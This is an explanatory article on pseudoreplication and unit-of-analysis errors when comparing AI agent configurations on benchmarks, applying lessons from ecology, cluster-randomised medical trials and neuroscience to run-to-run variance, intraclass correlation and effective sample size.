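# Pseudoreplication and unit-of-analysis errors when comparing AI agent configurations

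## What is compared, and what counts as one observation?

Pseudoreplication means treating measurements that depend on one another as independent evidence, or drawing conclusions about a kind of treatment from a single instance of it. A closely related term, the unit-of-analysis error, covers tests that count the wrong kind of thing, such as cells when the experimenter treated whole animals. Ecologists and medical statisticians have written about both for decades. The same errors occur when people compare AI agents. A developer changes a prompt or a setting, runs the old and new versions many times on a set of test problems, and checks whether the new version scores higher. A standard test treats the resulting hundreds or thousands of scores as independent. The scores often depend on one another, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

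### Agents, configurations and scores

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop by software called a scaffold. At each step, the model receives a record of everything that has happened so far and outputs an action, such as opening a file or running a command. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or steps. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

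A configuration is one fully specified agent: model, prompt, scaffold, tools, settings and limits. Changing one sentence in the prompt creates a new configuration. The other choices can matter as much as the model. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents operate specialist scientific software in 432 configurations, which varied in five ways: the background information in the prompt, the handling of the model's reasoning, the instruction to check its own answer, the time limit, and the size of the model. Background information had a larger effect than model size or any other factor on all three tasks where they ranked the effects.

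Developers compare configurations on a benchmark, a collection of tasks that each come with a working environment and a grader. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, each task is a real problem report from an open-source Python project. The grader runs the project's own tests, and the agent passes only if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. A run (Anthropic calls it a "trial") is one fresh attempt by one configuration at one task. It usually scores 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, though some graders give partial credit. A sweep is one run on every task, and the number on a leaderboard is typically the percentage of tasks solved in a sweep. Many papers call a sweep a "run", which causes some confusion about the number of runs.

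### Why the same configuration gives different results

A model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how one is chosen. Above 0, the software picks a token at random according to the probabilities, while at 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same input should give the same output every time.

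In practice, a model set to temperature 0 can still give different answers to the same request. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this mainly to changes in server load. Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. This shifts the probabilities very slightly, and when two tokens are almost tied, the model can pick a different one. The company's researchers sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd they split, with 992 giving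 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software rewritten to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

That difference is harmless in an encyclopedia-style answer, but an agent acts on what it has written, and each action changes what it reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows two runs of one model at temperature 0 on a task from Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens match, then one run continues with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked only in the file where it assumed the code would be, inserted its patch in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. The tools and the environment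 can also add variation, for instance through timing.

The effect of all this on a score varies from case to case. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate the variation. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, contains an accidental control. Two of its configurations differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts ran under identical conditions. Even at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail on those first attempts.

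Other agents hardly vary from run to run. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, six in none, and two in only some.

### Five hundred scores

Suppose a team wants to compare its current coding agent, configuration B, with configuration A, which differs only in that its prompt adds an instruction to write a failing test before editing any code. The team has 50 tasks, an ordinary number (Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50), and runs each configuration ten times on each task, every time from a clean copy of the environment. That gives 500 scores per configuration. A passes in 300 runs and B in 260.

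The *mean* is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. It is 0.60 for A and 0.52 for B, a gap of 8 percentage points. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely single scores scatter. When every score is 0 or 1, the variance equals mean × (1 − mean), which for A is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24.

The *standard error* describes how much the mean would typically vary if the team repeated the whole experiment. For n independent scores, it is √(variance/n). With n = 500, A's standard error is 2.2 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends about two standard errors on either side of the mean, here from 55.7% to 64.3%. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true value.

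A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two configurations were equally good. For the 8-point gap, the usual test on 500 scores a side gives about 0.01. Many researchers call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. A *false positive* is a significant result where no difference exists. If the team compared B with an exact copy of B, a correct test at that threshold would still give a false positive in about 5 of every 100 experiments. A test that treats the wrong unit as one observation can give false positives much more often.

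Everything in that calculation after the variance depends on n. The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, but repeated runs of the same task may not be. If a task is so easy that A always solves it, all ten runs pass, and the last nine add little information about how A would do on other tasks. If each of the 50 tasks gave the same result on all ten of its runs, whether pass or fail, the 500 scores would hold no more information about other tasks than 50 would, and the standard error would be 6.9 points instead of 2.2. One could defend a sample size of 500 (runs), 50 (tasks), 10 (sweeps) or 1 (the new prompt).

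### Units, clusters and the intraclass correlation

*Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* (Parsons, Teare and Sitch, 2018) distinguishes three units that are the same only in the simplest experiments. The *experimental unit* is the smallest thing that the experimenter can assign to a treatment at random and independently of the others. The *unit of observation* is the thing that a recorded outcome describes. The *unit of analysis* is whatever the statistical test counts as one data point.

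*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example in which two cages hold four mice each, and all the mice in one cage receive drug A while all those in the other receive drug B. A researcher can measure eight mice, but only the two cages received a treatment independently, so the sample size is two. Similarly, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports n = 1,000,000, although the student has only one experimental unit, observed a million times.

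In the team's experiment, the run is the experimental unit because each run could be randomly assigned to A or B without affecting any other run. The steps within a run can't be assigned separately, since they all belong to the configuration that started it. The run is also the unit of observation, because each run produces one score. The unit of analysis is still undecided, and it can differ from the unit of observation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a researcher who queries each of several models 20 times and averages each model's answers. This produces 20 observations per model, but the unit of analysis is the model.

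A *cluster* is a group of measurements that resemble one another because they share a source. Ten runs of one task form a cluster, since some tasks are easy and some are hard. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) says how strong the resemblance is. It splits the total variance into a part between clusters and a part within them:

ICC = variance between clusters / (variance between clusters + variance within clusters)

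The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 when two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 when all runs of each task agree. The counts from *cua-speedrun*, with five runs per task, give an ICC of about 0.93, so the second to fifth runs added little information about how the agent would do on other tasks. Statisticians use the ICC to calculate the design effect, a correction factor for how much clustering inflates the variance of a mean.

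An ICC can be interpreted only if one knows what the clusters are. Wiedmann and colleagues report an ICC of 0.46, counting only runs that made a genuine attempt. Their clusters are repeated runs of the same configuration, so differences between configurations account for 46% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs account for the other 54%. A high ICC is welcome in their study because it means that a single run gives a good deal of information about a configuration. When the clusters are tasks and the aim is to generalise to other tasks, a high ICC means that repeated runs of the same task are mostly redundant.

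### The unit depends on the claim

Parsons and colleagues describe maize plants in several growth rooms, an example that applies well to agent comparisons. If the experimenters vary the light and temperature of the rooms, they can draw conclusions only about rooms, however many plants they measure. If they instead give each plant one of two fertilisers and then spread the plants over similar rooms, the plant is the experimental unit. Each plant is then a true replicate, although the analysis must still allow for the resemblance between plants from the same room. The sample size therefore depends on what the experimenters want to know and which units they assigned to treatments, even when the rooms and measurements are the same.

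Suppose the team claims only that A beats B on these 50 tasks. If the experiment were repeated, the tasks would stay the same and only the runs would vary, so all 500 runs of each configuration are true replicates. There are ten runs on each task, and each task can have its own success rate. The differences between those rates add no noise, because the tasks are fixed. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case of an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Every run through the full set then scores exactly 50%. The mean therefore has no sampling error, though the textbook formula applied to 500 such scores would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

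Real data are consistent with this. In one of the settings that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 31.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across ten sweeps. If every task had had the same 31.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points. Treating each sweep's percentage as one observation gives a sample size of 10. Comparing ten percentages for A with ten for B is a valid test of the claim about these tasks, and differences between tasks don't add to the noise. However, running the same 50 tasks ten times doesn't show how A and B would compare on other tasks.

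Most teams want to know which configuration will do better on tasks outside the 50 they tested, because they will ship the winning prompt and users will bring other problems. Repeating the experiment to test the claim that A beats B on tasks like these would involve 50 new tasks, so the tasks are the sample and n is 50. Each task is a sampled unit that supplies one difference between A and B. It is not strictly an experimental unit, because every task goes to both configurations instead of being assigned to one. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), a study of an agent benchmark, uses this approach in its main analysis. It averages the differences within each task, takes the mean across tasks, and bases the uncertainty on the number of tasks.

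*New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, calls the two targets "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in the benchmark) and "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An interval computed by pooling all the scores can be the wrong width for both. Ye cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues (2026) from repeated runs on coding problems, where the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

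The wider claim treats the 50 tasks as a random sample from some population. A team that collected its tasks from bug reports did not sample at random, and no formula can correct for that. "Tasks like these" then means tasks the team would have found by collecting them the same way. That population is vague, but a claim about it is still closer to what the team needs than a claim about 50 particular bugs.

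Finally, somebody may conclude that telling agents to write tests first improves their work. This claim is about a kind of prompt, but the team has tried only one prompt of that kind, and another wording might do better or worse. The sample size for this claim is therefore 1. Lin makes the corresponding point about studies that vary prompts within a single model, where the experimental unit is the prompt condition, however many responses each condition gets. Running A and B on 5,000 tasks would leave the sample size at 1 because all those runs would use the same two prompts. To increase it, the team would have to write several prompts with the test-first instruction and several without it, run them all, and count each prompt as one observation.

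## What did ecology and medicine learn about counting the wrong unit?

Drawing a general conclusion from a single treated unit is an old mistake. In 1923 Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, analysed a potato experiment in which only one half of the field had received farmyard manure. He tested for an effect of manure across many small plots. Because all the manured plots were in the same half, the test could not separate the effect of manure from any other difference between the two halves. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, recounts that Fisher soon recognised the error. In his 1925 textbook, Fisher analysed only the manured half and did not mention the original test.

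Stuart Hurlbert, an ecologist at San Diego State University, introduced the word "pseudoreplication" for this kind of error. He defined it as using inferential statistics (methods such as p-values, which generalise from a sample) to test for a treatment effect when the treatment has no replicates or the replicates are not independent. The error depends on both the design and the analysis. A researcher who fertilises one lake and leaves another alone can plot what happens without pseudoreplicating, but commits the error by taking 50 water samples from each lake and running a test as if each sample were a separate lake.

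Hurlbert examined 176 field experiments, most of them published in the late 1970s, and found pseudoreplication in 48 (27%). Only 101 of the 176 used inferential statistics and so could have made the error, and among those the share was 48%. That share was lowest for freshwater plankton (26%), where replication is easy, and much higher for small mammals (57%) and for life on the shore and sea floor (62%). Hurlbert did not pick the papers at random, and the exact rate depends on which papers are sampled. Eleven of his graduate students surveyed other topics, including laboratory work, and found the error in 26% of the reports that used inferential statistics and described their design clearly.

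### Three ways to pseudoreplicate

In *simple pseudoreplication*, each treatment has only one experimental unit, and the researcher counts several samples from that unit as replicates. Hurlbert imagines a herbicide that has no effect at all on beetles. A researcher divides a field in two, sprays one half, and counts the beetles in sample squares in each. The halves look identical, but one has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. With enough samples, a t-test (a standard test for comparing two means) will detect that difference, and the researcher will credit it to the herbicide. In the correct design, the researcher marks out small plots all over the field and chooses at random which ones to spray. Hurlbert calculated how often each design would give a false positive:

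| Samples or plots per treatment | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half-field per treatment | 6% | 9% | 16% | 42% | 88% |
| Many plots, assigned at random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the first design, collecting more data makes a false conclusion almost certain, although more data normally makes a conclusion safer. The same would happen if a team had configurations A and B each build one web application and then checked 300 features of each. A test on 300 checks per application might well show that the two applications differ, but two applications built by A would probably differ too.

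*Temporal pseudoreplication* is the same error made over time. A researcher samples one unit on several dates and counts each date as a replicate. One of Hurlbert's examples is a 1965 study of how two weedkillers affected plankton in farm ponds. Successive samples from one pond resemble each other because much of this week's plankton descends from last week's. An agent evaluation makes the same error if each configuration manages a simulated shop once, for 100 days, and the evaluator treats the daily profits as 100 independent results. The daily profits aren't independent, because a bad purchase on day 3 can depress them for weeks.

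The third type, *sacrificial pseudoreplication*, occurs in experiments that do have replicates. Hurlbert invents a study of whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles. The researcher puts fox-proof fences around two plots, leaves two others open, and traps voles a month later. In the fenced plots, 22 of 35 voles and 9 of 16 are male. In the open plots, the counts are 15 of 25 and 97 of 227. The researcher finds no significant difference between the two fenced plots or between the two open ones, so he pools the counts within each pair. The pooled samples are 61% male with fences and 44% male without, and a chi-square test comparing these proportions gives a p-value just under 0.05.

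The whole result comes from one plot, which had 43% males and supplied 227 of the 303 voles. The other three had between 56% and 63% males. If each plot counts once, the treatment averages are 59.5% and 51.5%, and a t-test on the four percentages gives a p-value of about 0.47. Pooling "sacrifices" the information about how much plots differ under the same treatment, which is needed to judge whether the difference between treatments is unusual. The preliminary check doesn't justify pooling, because two plots are never identical and a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was small.

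The agent team from the previous section would do something similar if it pooled its 500 scores per configuration to support a claim about other tasks. Its data show how much the gap between A and B varies from task to task, but the pooled test doesn't account for that variation.

### Why treatments should be mixed together

Replicates can also fail because of where they are placed. Hurlbert describes eight aquariums in a row on a laboratory bench, with the pesticide DDT in the four on the left. Somebody leaves an open bottle of formaldehyde at the right end of the bench, and the fumes harm the plankton in the untreated tanks. The researcher doesn't notice and wrongly reports that DDT stimulates photosynthesis.

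Hurlbert's remedy is *interspersion*, which means mixing the treatments together in space and time. If treated and untreated tanks had alternated along the bench, the fumes would have reached some of each. This would have increased the scatter within both groups and made a real effect harder to detect, but it would have been unlikely to create a false one. Tanks can also share equipment. If one pump supplies all the tanks with DDT and another supplies the rest, a contaminated pump affects every tank in its group, however well the researcher has mixed their positions. Hurlbert recommends giving each tank its own supply or connecting every tank to the same one.

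Random assignment usually mixes treatments, but in a small experiment it can separate them by chance. If two treatments are randomly assigned to a row of tanks, with four tanks each, there is about a 3% chance that all the tanks of one kind end up on the same side. With three tanks each, the chance is 10%. Researchers can avoid this by randomising within neighbouring pairs of tanks or by redrawing any badly separated layout. Fisher opposed departures from strict randomisation because the researcher then no longer knows the exact false-positive rate. William Gossett ("Student") preferred regular, balanced layouts. Hurlbert largely sides with Gossett, because the 5% rate that Fisher wanted to protect is an average over all possible layouts, while the experimenter uses only one, and a well-mixed layout probably has a rate below 5%. Agent developers can apply the same idea by alternating runs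 of the two configurations.

### Randomising groups in medicine

Medical researchers often have to assign treatments to whole groups. A radio campaign against smoking reaches everyone in a town, and a doctor who has learned a new method cannot forget it when treating patients in the control group. In *Randomization by Group* (1978), the biostatistician Jerome Cornfield warned that randomising groups and then analysing individuals as if each had been randomised was "an exercise in self-deception".

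Cornfield pointed out two problems with randomising groups. People in the same group tend to resemble one another, so the mean of a treatment arm varies more than it would with the same number of unrelated people. Trials also usually have few groups, which leaves little information for estimating how much groups vary.

The first cost has a simple formula. Suppose one arm of a trial contains k clinics with m patients each, and a patient's outcome has variance σ². Write ρ for the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that lies between clinics. The variance between clinics is then ρσ², and the variance within them is (1 − ρ)σ². The arm's mean averages the first part over only k clinics and the second part over all km patients:

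variance of the mean = ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km)

If the patients were all independent, the variance would be σ²/(km). Taking that out as a factor gives

variance of the mean = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the *design effect*. It is 1 when patients in the same clinic are no more alike than patients in different clinics, and m when they are all identical. Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent patients who would provide the same information:

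effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In a hypothetical trial of a new programme for controlling blood pressure, ten clinics adopt the programme and ten continue as before. Each clinic enrols 50 patients, so there are 500 per arm. Blood pressure reaches the target in 300 patients with the programme and 260 without it, the same counts as in the agent team's comparison. An analysis that treats the patients as independent gives a difference of 8 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1 points and a p-value of about 0.01.

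Suppose the ICC is 0.05, so that only a twentieth of the variance lies between clinics. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the 500 patients in each arm provide as much information as 145 independent ones. The standard error of the difference increases by a factor of √3.45, to 5.8 points. Cornfield's second penalty is the loss of *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating random variation. Here there are 18 (20 clinics minus the two means that the analysis estimates). With the larger standard error and fewer degrees of freedom, the p-value rises to about 0.19. Because each clinic has so many patients, even a weak resemblance between patients in the same clinic is enough to make a significant result inconclusive.

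Enrolling more patients in the same clinics would hardly help. With 500 patients per clinic instead of 50, the effective sample size would increase only from 145 to 193 per arm. It can never exceed k/ρ, here 200. To reach the effective sample size that the naive analysis assumed, the researchers would need about 35 clinics per arm, with 50 patients each.

Each clinic in the trial receives only one treatment, whereas both agent configurations usually attempt each benchmark task. The formula therefore applies directly to one configuration's average score, but not to the difference in average score between two configurations that attempt the same tasks.

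The statisticians Allan Donner and Neil Klar did much to make these ideas standard practice. Their textbook *Design and Analysis of Cluster Randomization Trials in Health Research* (2000) explains how to plan and analyse trials that randomise groups. Simpson, Klar and Donner (1995) reviewed 21 such trials of disease prevention. Only four allowed for clustering when planning the sample size, and 12 did so in the analysis. The nine that did not allow for it in the analysis were 43% of the total, close to the rate Hurlbert found in ecology.

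Medicine then built the correction into its reporting rules. CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials that many medical journals use, gained an extension for cluster-randomised trials in 2004, updated in 2012. Under the extension, researchers should explain why they randomised groups, give the number of clusters, and say how they allowed for clustering in both the sample size and the analysis. They should also report the ICC of each main outcome, which readers can use to calculate the design effect and other researchers can use to plan their own trials.

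### Neuroscience and the criteria for a genuine replicate

Laboratory biologists kept making the error after these warnings. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. He found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little information to be sure. One issue is a small sample, but the uncertain 36% points to a separate problem, which is that readers can't check what was counted if papers don't report it.

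Degrees of freedom often reveal the mistake. Lazic describes an experiment in which ten rats, split between a treatment and a control group, take a balance test on three consecutive days. The researcher reports a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.045. A t-test comparing two groups with ten rats in total has only eight degrees of freedom, so the researcher must have counted 30 measurements as 30 rats. With eight degrees of freedom, the same test statistic gives a p-value of 0.069.

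In other cases the error is far larger. Lazic simulated ten measurements on each of two rats from a population whose true mean was 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gave a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true value. Averaging each rat's measurements first gave an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. The second interval is too wide to be useful, but it correctly reflects how little we can learn about a population from two rats. Lazic also cites a calculation showing that, with two groups of ten measurements each and an ICC of 0.30 within groups, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive 37% of the time.

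Eight years later, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, surveyed 200 studies in which researchers treated parent animals and measured their offspring. They chose this design because regulators give clear guidance that pups from the same litter are not separate replicates, since the treatment goes to the mother or father. Even so, only 22% of the studies had counted correctly, while 46% had pseudoreplicated and 32% did not give enough information to tell.

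Lazic and colleagues set three conditions that an experimental unit must meet to count as a genuine replicate:

1. The researcher assigns each unit to a treatment at random and independently of the others.
2. The researcher applies the treatment to each unit independently. If several mice share a water bottle and somebody puts in twice the intended dose, all of them get the wrong dose together. With separate injections, a mistake affects only one mouse.
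3. The units do not influence one another, especially on the outcome that the researcher measures.

An agent run can meet all three conditions, depending on how the team sets up the test. If one run leaves behind notes or files that the next run reads, the third condition fails even though the team started each run separately.

One animal can provide several units. Two patches of its skin can be separate units if the researcher can treat them independently. Periods when the animal is on or off a drug can also be separate units, although biologists dispute how to count mice that receive both treatments repeatedly.

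Lazic and colleagues use the term "biological unit" for the thing a hypothesis is about, and this unit needs replicates too. To show that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice, a researcher has to test several strains of each kind, no matter how many mice come from each strain. Similarly, a researcher has to test several test-first prompts to support a claim about such prompts.

### Is the accusation overused?

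Some ecologists think concern about pseudoreplication has done harm. Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, argues that it pushes researchers towards small experiments, which are easy to replicate but may not answer the question. For example, an experiment on microbes in a bottle can't show how predators affect a forest. Oksanen thinks researchers should first choose a scale that suits the question, even if they can then study only one treated area and one control. Others can repeat the experiment elsewhere, and a later analysis can combine the results.

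Oksanen's second argument is that if a theory predicts something will happen in every system of a certain kind, any one of those systems can test it. Ecologists who removed a major predator from a stretch of rocky shore predicted that the whole community would change drastically, and it did. The change was far outside the normal variation on those shores, so Oksanen sees no need to repeat the experiment on a second shore.

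Oksanen also defends calculating p-values in such cases. He separates two ways in which a difference could arise without a treatment effect. One is sampling error and random variation within each site, with probability p_v, which a statistical test can estimate. The other is some local factor besides the treatment, with probability p_l, which only knowledge of the system can estimate. The probability that at least one of them accounts for the difference is

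p₀ = p_v + p_l − p_v × p_l

If experts agree that p_l is close to zero, the ordinary p-value is a fair guide. Oksanen considers it discourteous to omit that p-value and thinks "pseudoreplication" is an unfair label for a reasonable method.

In *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters* (2004), Hurlbert replied that he had never condemned experiments without replicates. In his original paper, he had called them "neither surprising nor bad" and praised experiments on whole lakes and watersheds that mostly used no inferential statistics. He objected to presenting a p-value from such an experiment as evidence of a treatment effect. Two lakes always differ in some way, so with enough samples from each, the probability of a significant difference approaches 100% even if the treatment does nothing. Half the time, the difference will also be in the direction the theory predicts.

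He also corrected the summary of his 1984 paper, which had overstated the case by implying that nobody can validly test a treatment without replicating it. A researcher could, for instance, give each of several fields a different amount of fertiliser and fit a line through the yields. The scatter of the fields around the line then measures the random variation that the test needs to account for.

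Oksanen, in *The devil lies in details*, answered that the 50% figure applies only to theories that predict just the direction of a change. His own experiments test predictions of changes far greater than the system normally shows, which rarely happen by chance. He conceded that the label is fair when researchers present a contrast from a flawed design as a statistically demonstrated effect. He proposed calling experiments that can't meet the usual standards "experimental events", whose interpretation depends on whether readers find any other explanation plausible.

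By this point, Oksanen and Hurlbert agreed that a very large effect can be convincing without replicates, and that a p-value based on samples within a single unit does not by itself demonstrate a treatment effect. They still disagreed about whether such statistics are useful. Oksanen thought that error bars help readers judge whether a contrast is too large to have another cause, whereas Hurlbert had argued in his 1984 paper that variation within a unit is useless for assessing treatment effects. Oksanen's case for single treated units helps agent developers only when effects are large. Bjarnason and colleagues found that sweeps of an unchanged agent could differ by up to 6 percentage points. If a new tool raised a score from 10% to 60% in one sweep, few people would attribute that to chance. But a rise from 52% to 55% would be within the range they found, and most comparisons of prompts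 and settings involve differences of about that size.

Other critics focus more on how reviewers use the term. Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, object that the idea became a test for accepting or rejecting papers with very little critical analysis. Davies and Gray (2015), in *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn*, defend studies of natural experiments, in which a chance event such as a fire strikes a single site. Researchers can't replicate such an event, and refusing to publish the data would waste what others could learn from it.

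Colegrave and Ruxton (2018) argue more narrowly that having non-independent data points is not the same as pseudoreplicating. They ask researchers to show that they have limited the risk of pseudoreplication and dealt with it in the analysis. This fits Hurlbert's definition, since a researcher who measures ten pups per litter and analyses litter averages has made no error. Nested data can also answer questions about the nested units themselves. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, offer a method for researchers who treat pregnant animals but want to draw conclusions about individual offspring.

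Even a correct analysis can't make up for too few replicates. Lazic and colleagues (2018) pointed out that even with only two pups per litter, analyzing litters instead of pups halves the sample size. The experiment may then have little chance of detecting a real effect. They conclude that researchers have to solve the problem when they design the experiment, by replicating at the right level.

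## Can one run supply many observations?

A single run can yield many measurements. An evaluator can record whether each tool call worked, score the result at several checkpoints, split the final grade into sub-scores, or have several graders mark the same transcript (the full record of the run). All of these measurements describe one attempt at one task. Like three days of balance tests on the same ten rats, they contain less information than the same number of independent measurements would.

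### Why one early choice affects the rest

An agent bases each action on its record so far. If it misjudges early on which file contains a bug, it will probably edit the wrong file and then write tests for that edit. The checkpoints for locating the bug, fixing it and testing the fix would then all fail because of one decision.

Runs on the same task also diverge almost immediately. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of such runs and found that the first difference always came within the first 1% of the transcript. For one agent, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. Nearly every checkpoint therefore comes after the runs have diverged.

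*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites data on SWE-agent, a scaffold for coding agents. With GPT-4 as the model, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of this gap may reflect task difficulty, since a hard task makes both the first edit and the next one more likely to fail. Either way, the outcomes of edits within a run are correlated, so the edits are not independent observations.

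Dependence between steps also changes the chance that a run finishes without an error. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, an agent has slightly less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. If the same number of errors cluster in fewer runs, more runs finish without any.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measures this clustering with a "stickiness ratio", the probability of an error straight after another error divided by the probability of an error after a correct step. A ratio of 1 would mean that the previous step made no difference. The study also separates root faults from cascades, the later errors they cause. Counting a root fault and its nine cascades as ten failures would count the same mistake ten times.

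Agents recover from many errors, so the correlation within a run is far from perfect. But recoveries cluster too. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type.

### How much a run is worth

Suppose the team from the first section moves to longer tasks with 80 checkpoints each and runs configuration A once on each of 20 tasks, which produces 1,600 scores. If the ICC for checkpoints in the same run is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.3 = 24.7, so the 1,600 scores carry as much information as about 65 independent ones. If A passes 60% of the checkpoints, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, when it should be 6.1.

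Adding checkpoints hardly helps, just as enrolling more patients in the same clinics hardly helped. The effective sample size of one run with m checkpoints is

m / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC] = 1 / [ICC + (1 − ICC)/m]

As m grows, the term (1 − ICC)/m shrinks towards zero and the whole expression approaches 1/ICC. A run can never be worth more than that:

| Checkpoints in the run | 5 | 20 | 80 | 1,000 | No limit |
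|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC = 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| ICC = 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| ICC = 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

These figures describe precision, but they don't make a significance test possible with only one run. A single run gives no information about how much runs differ, so the ICC has to be estimated from several. In the example, a test should also use the degrees of freedom for 20 runs, not 65 observations.

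The limit can rule out an experiment before it starts. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a quick check for trials with a fixed number of clusters. The check multiplies the number of independent individuals each arm would need by the ICC. If the product exceeds the number of clusters per arm, no cluster size will be large enough. Their example is a trial meant to raise breastfeeding rates from 40% to 50%, with 20 teams of midwives per arm. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, it would need 385 independent women per arm. With an ICC of 0.005, the product is about 2, so 20 teams are enough. With an ICC of 0.07, the product is about 27, so the trial cannot reach an 80% chance of detection however many women each team enrols.

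The same check applies to two agent configurations tested in separate sets of runs. With an ICC of 0.3, the team would need at least 116 runs of each configuration to detect a rise from 40% to 50% of checkpoints passed. Twenty runs of each would be too few, however many checkpoints each run has.

The simplest correct analysis is to reduce each run to one number, such as the share of checkpoints passed, and compare those numbers. Krishnamachari recommends this as the default for students. *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* (McNabb and Murayama, 2021) shows that when clusters (here, runs) are equal in size, averaging each one is mathematically equivalent to fitting a multilevel model.

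Some agent studies already account for this. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) has 284 measurements from runs on 72 software issues but bases its confidence intervals on the 72 issues. *WorkWorlds* (2026), which tests agents on office work in a simulated company, treats all the grading criteria for one task as a cluster because they share a request and an environment.

### A benchmark with 3,128 checkpoints

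Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) built *ReplicatorBench* to test whether agents can replicate published findings in the social and behavioural sciences. It covers 39 papers, each with a finding that human researchers had already tried to replicate. The agent extracts the key facts from the paper, looks for new data online, plans and runs an analysis, and decides whether the finding holds up. The benchmark has 3,128 gradable checkpoints, or about 80 per paper. Each paper has 24 checkpoints for extracting facts, 30 for the plan, 10 for the execution, 13 for the interpretation and one for the final verdict. The remaining 86 checkpoints in the benchmark are for the web searches.

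The researchers supply the new data for the later stages, so a failed search doesn't ruin the analysis. This removes one source of dependence, but other errors can still spread. In one run, the agent loaded a file with almost the same name as the right one while translating an analysis into Python. The code ran without crashing, and the agent reached the wrong conclusion.

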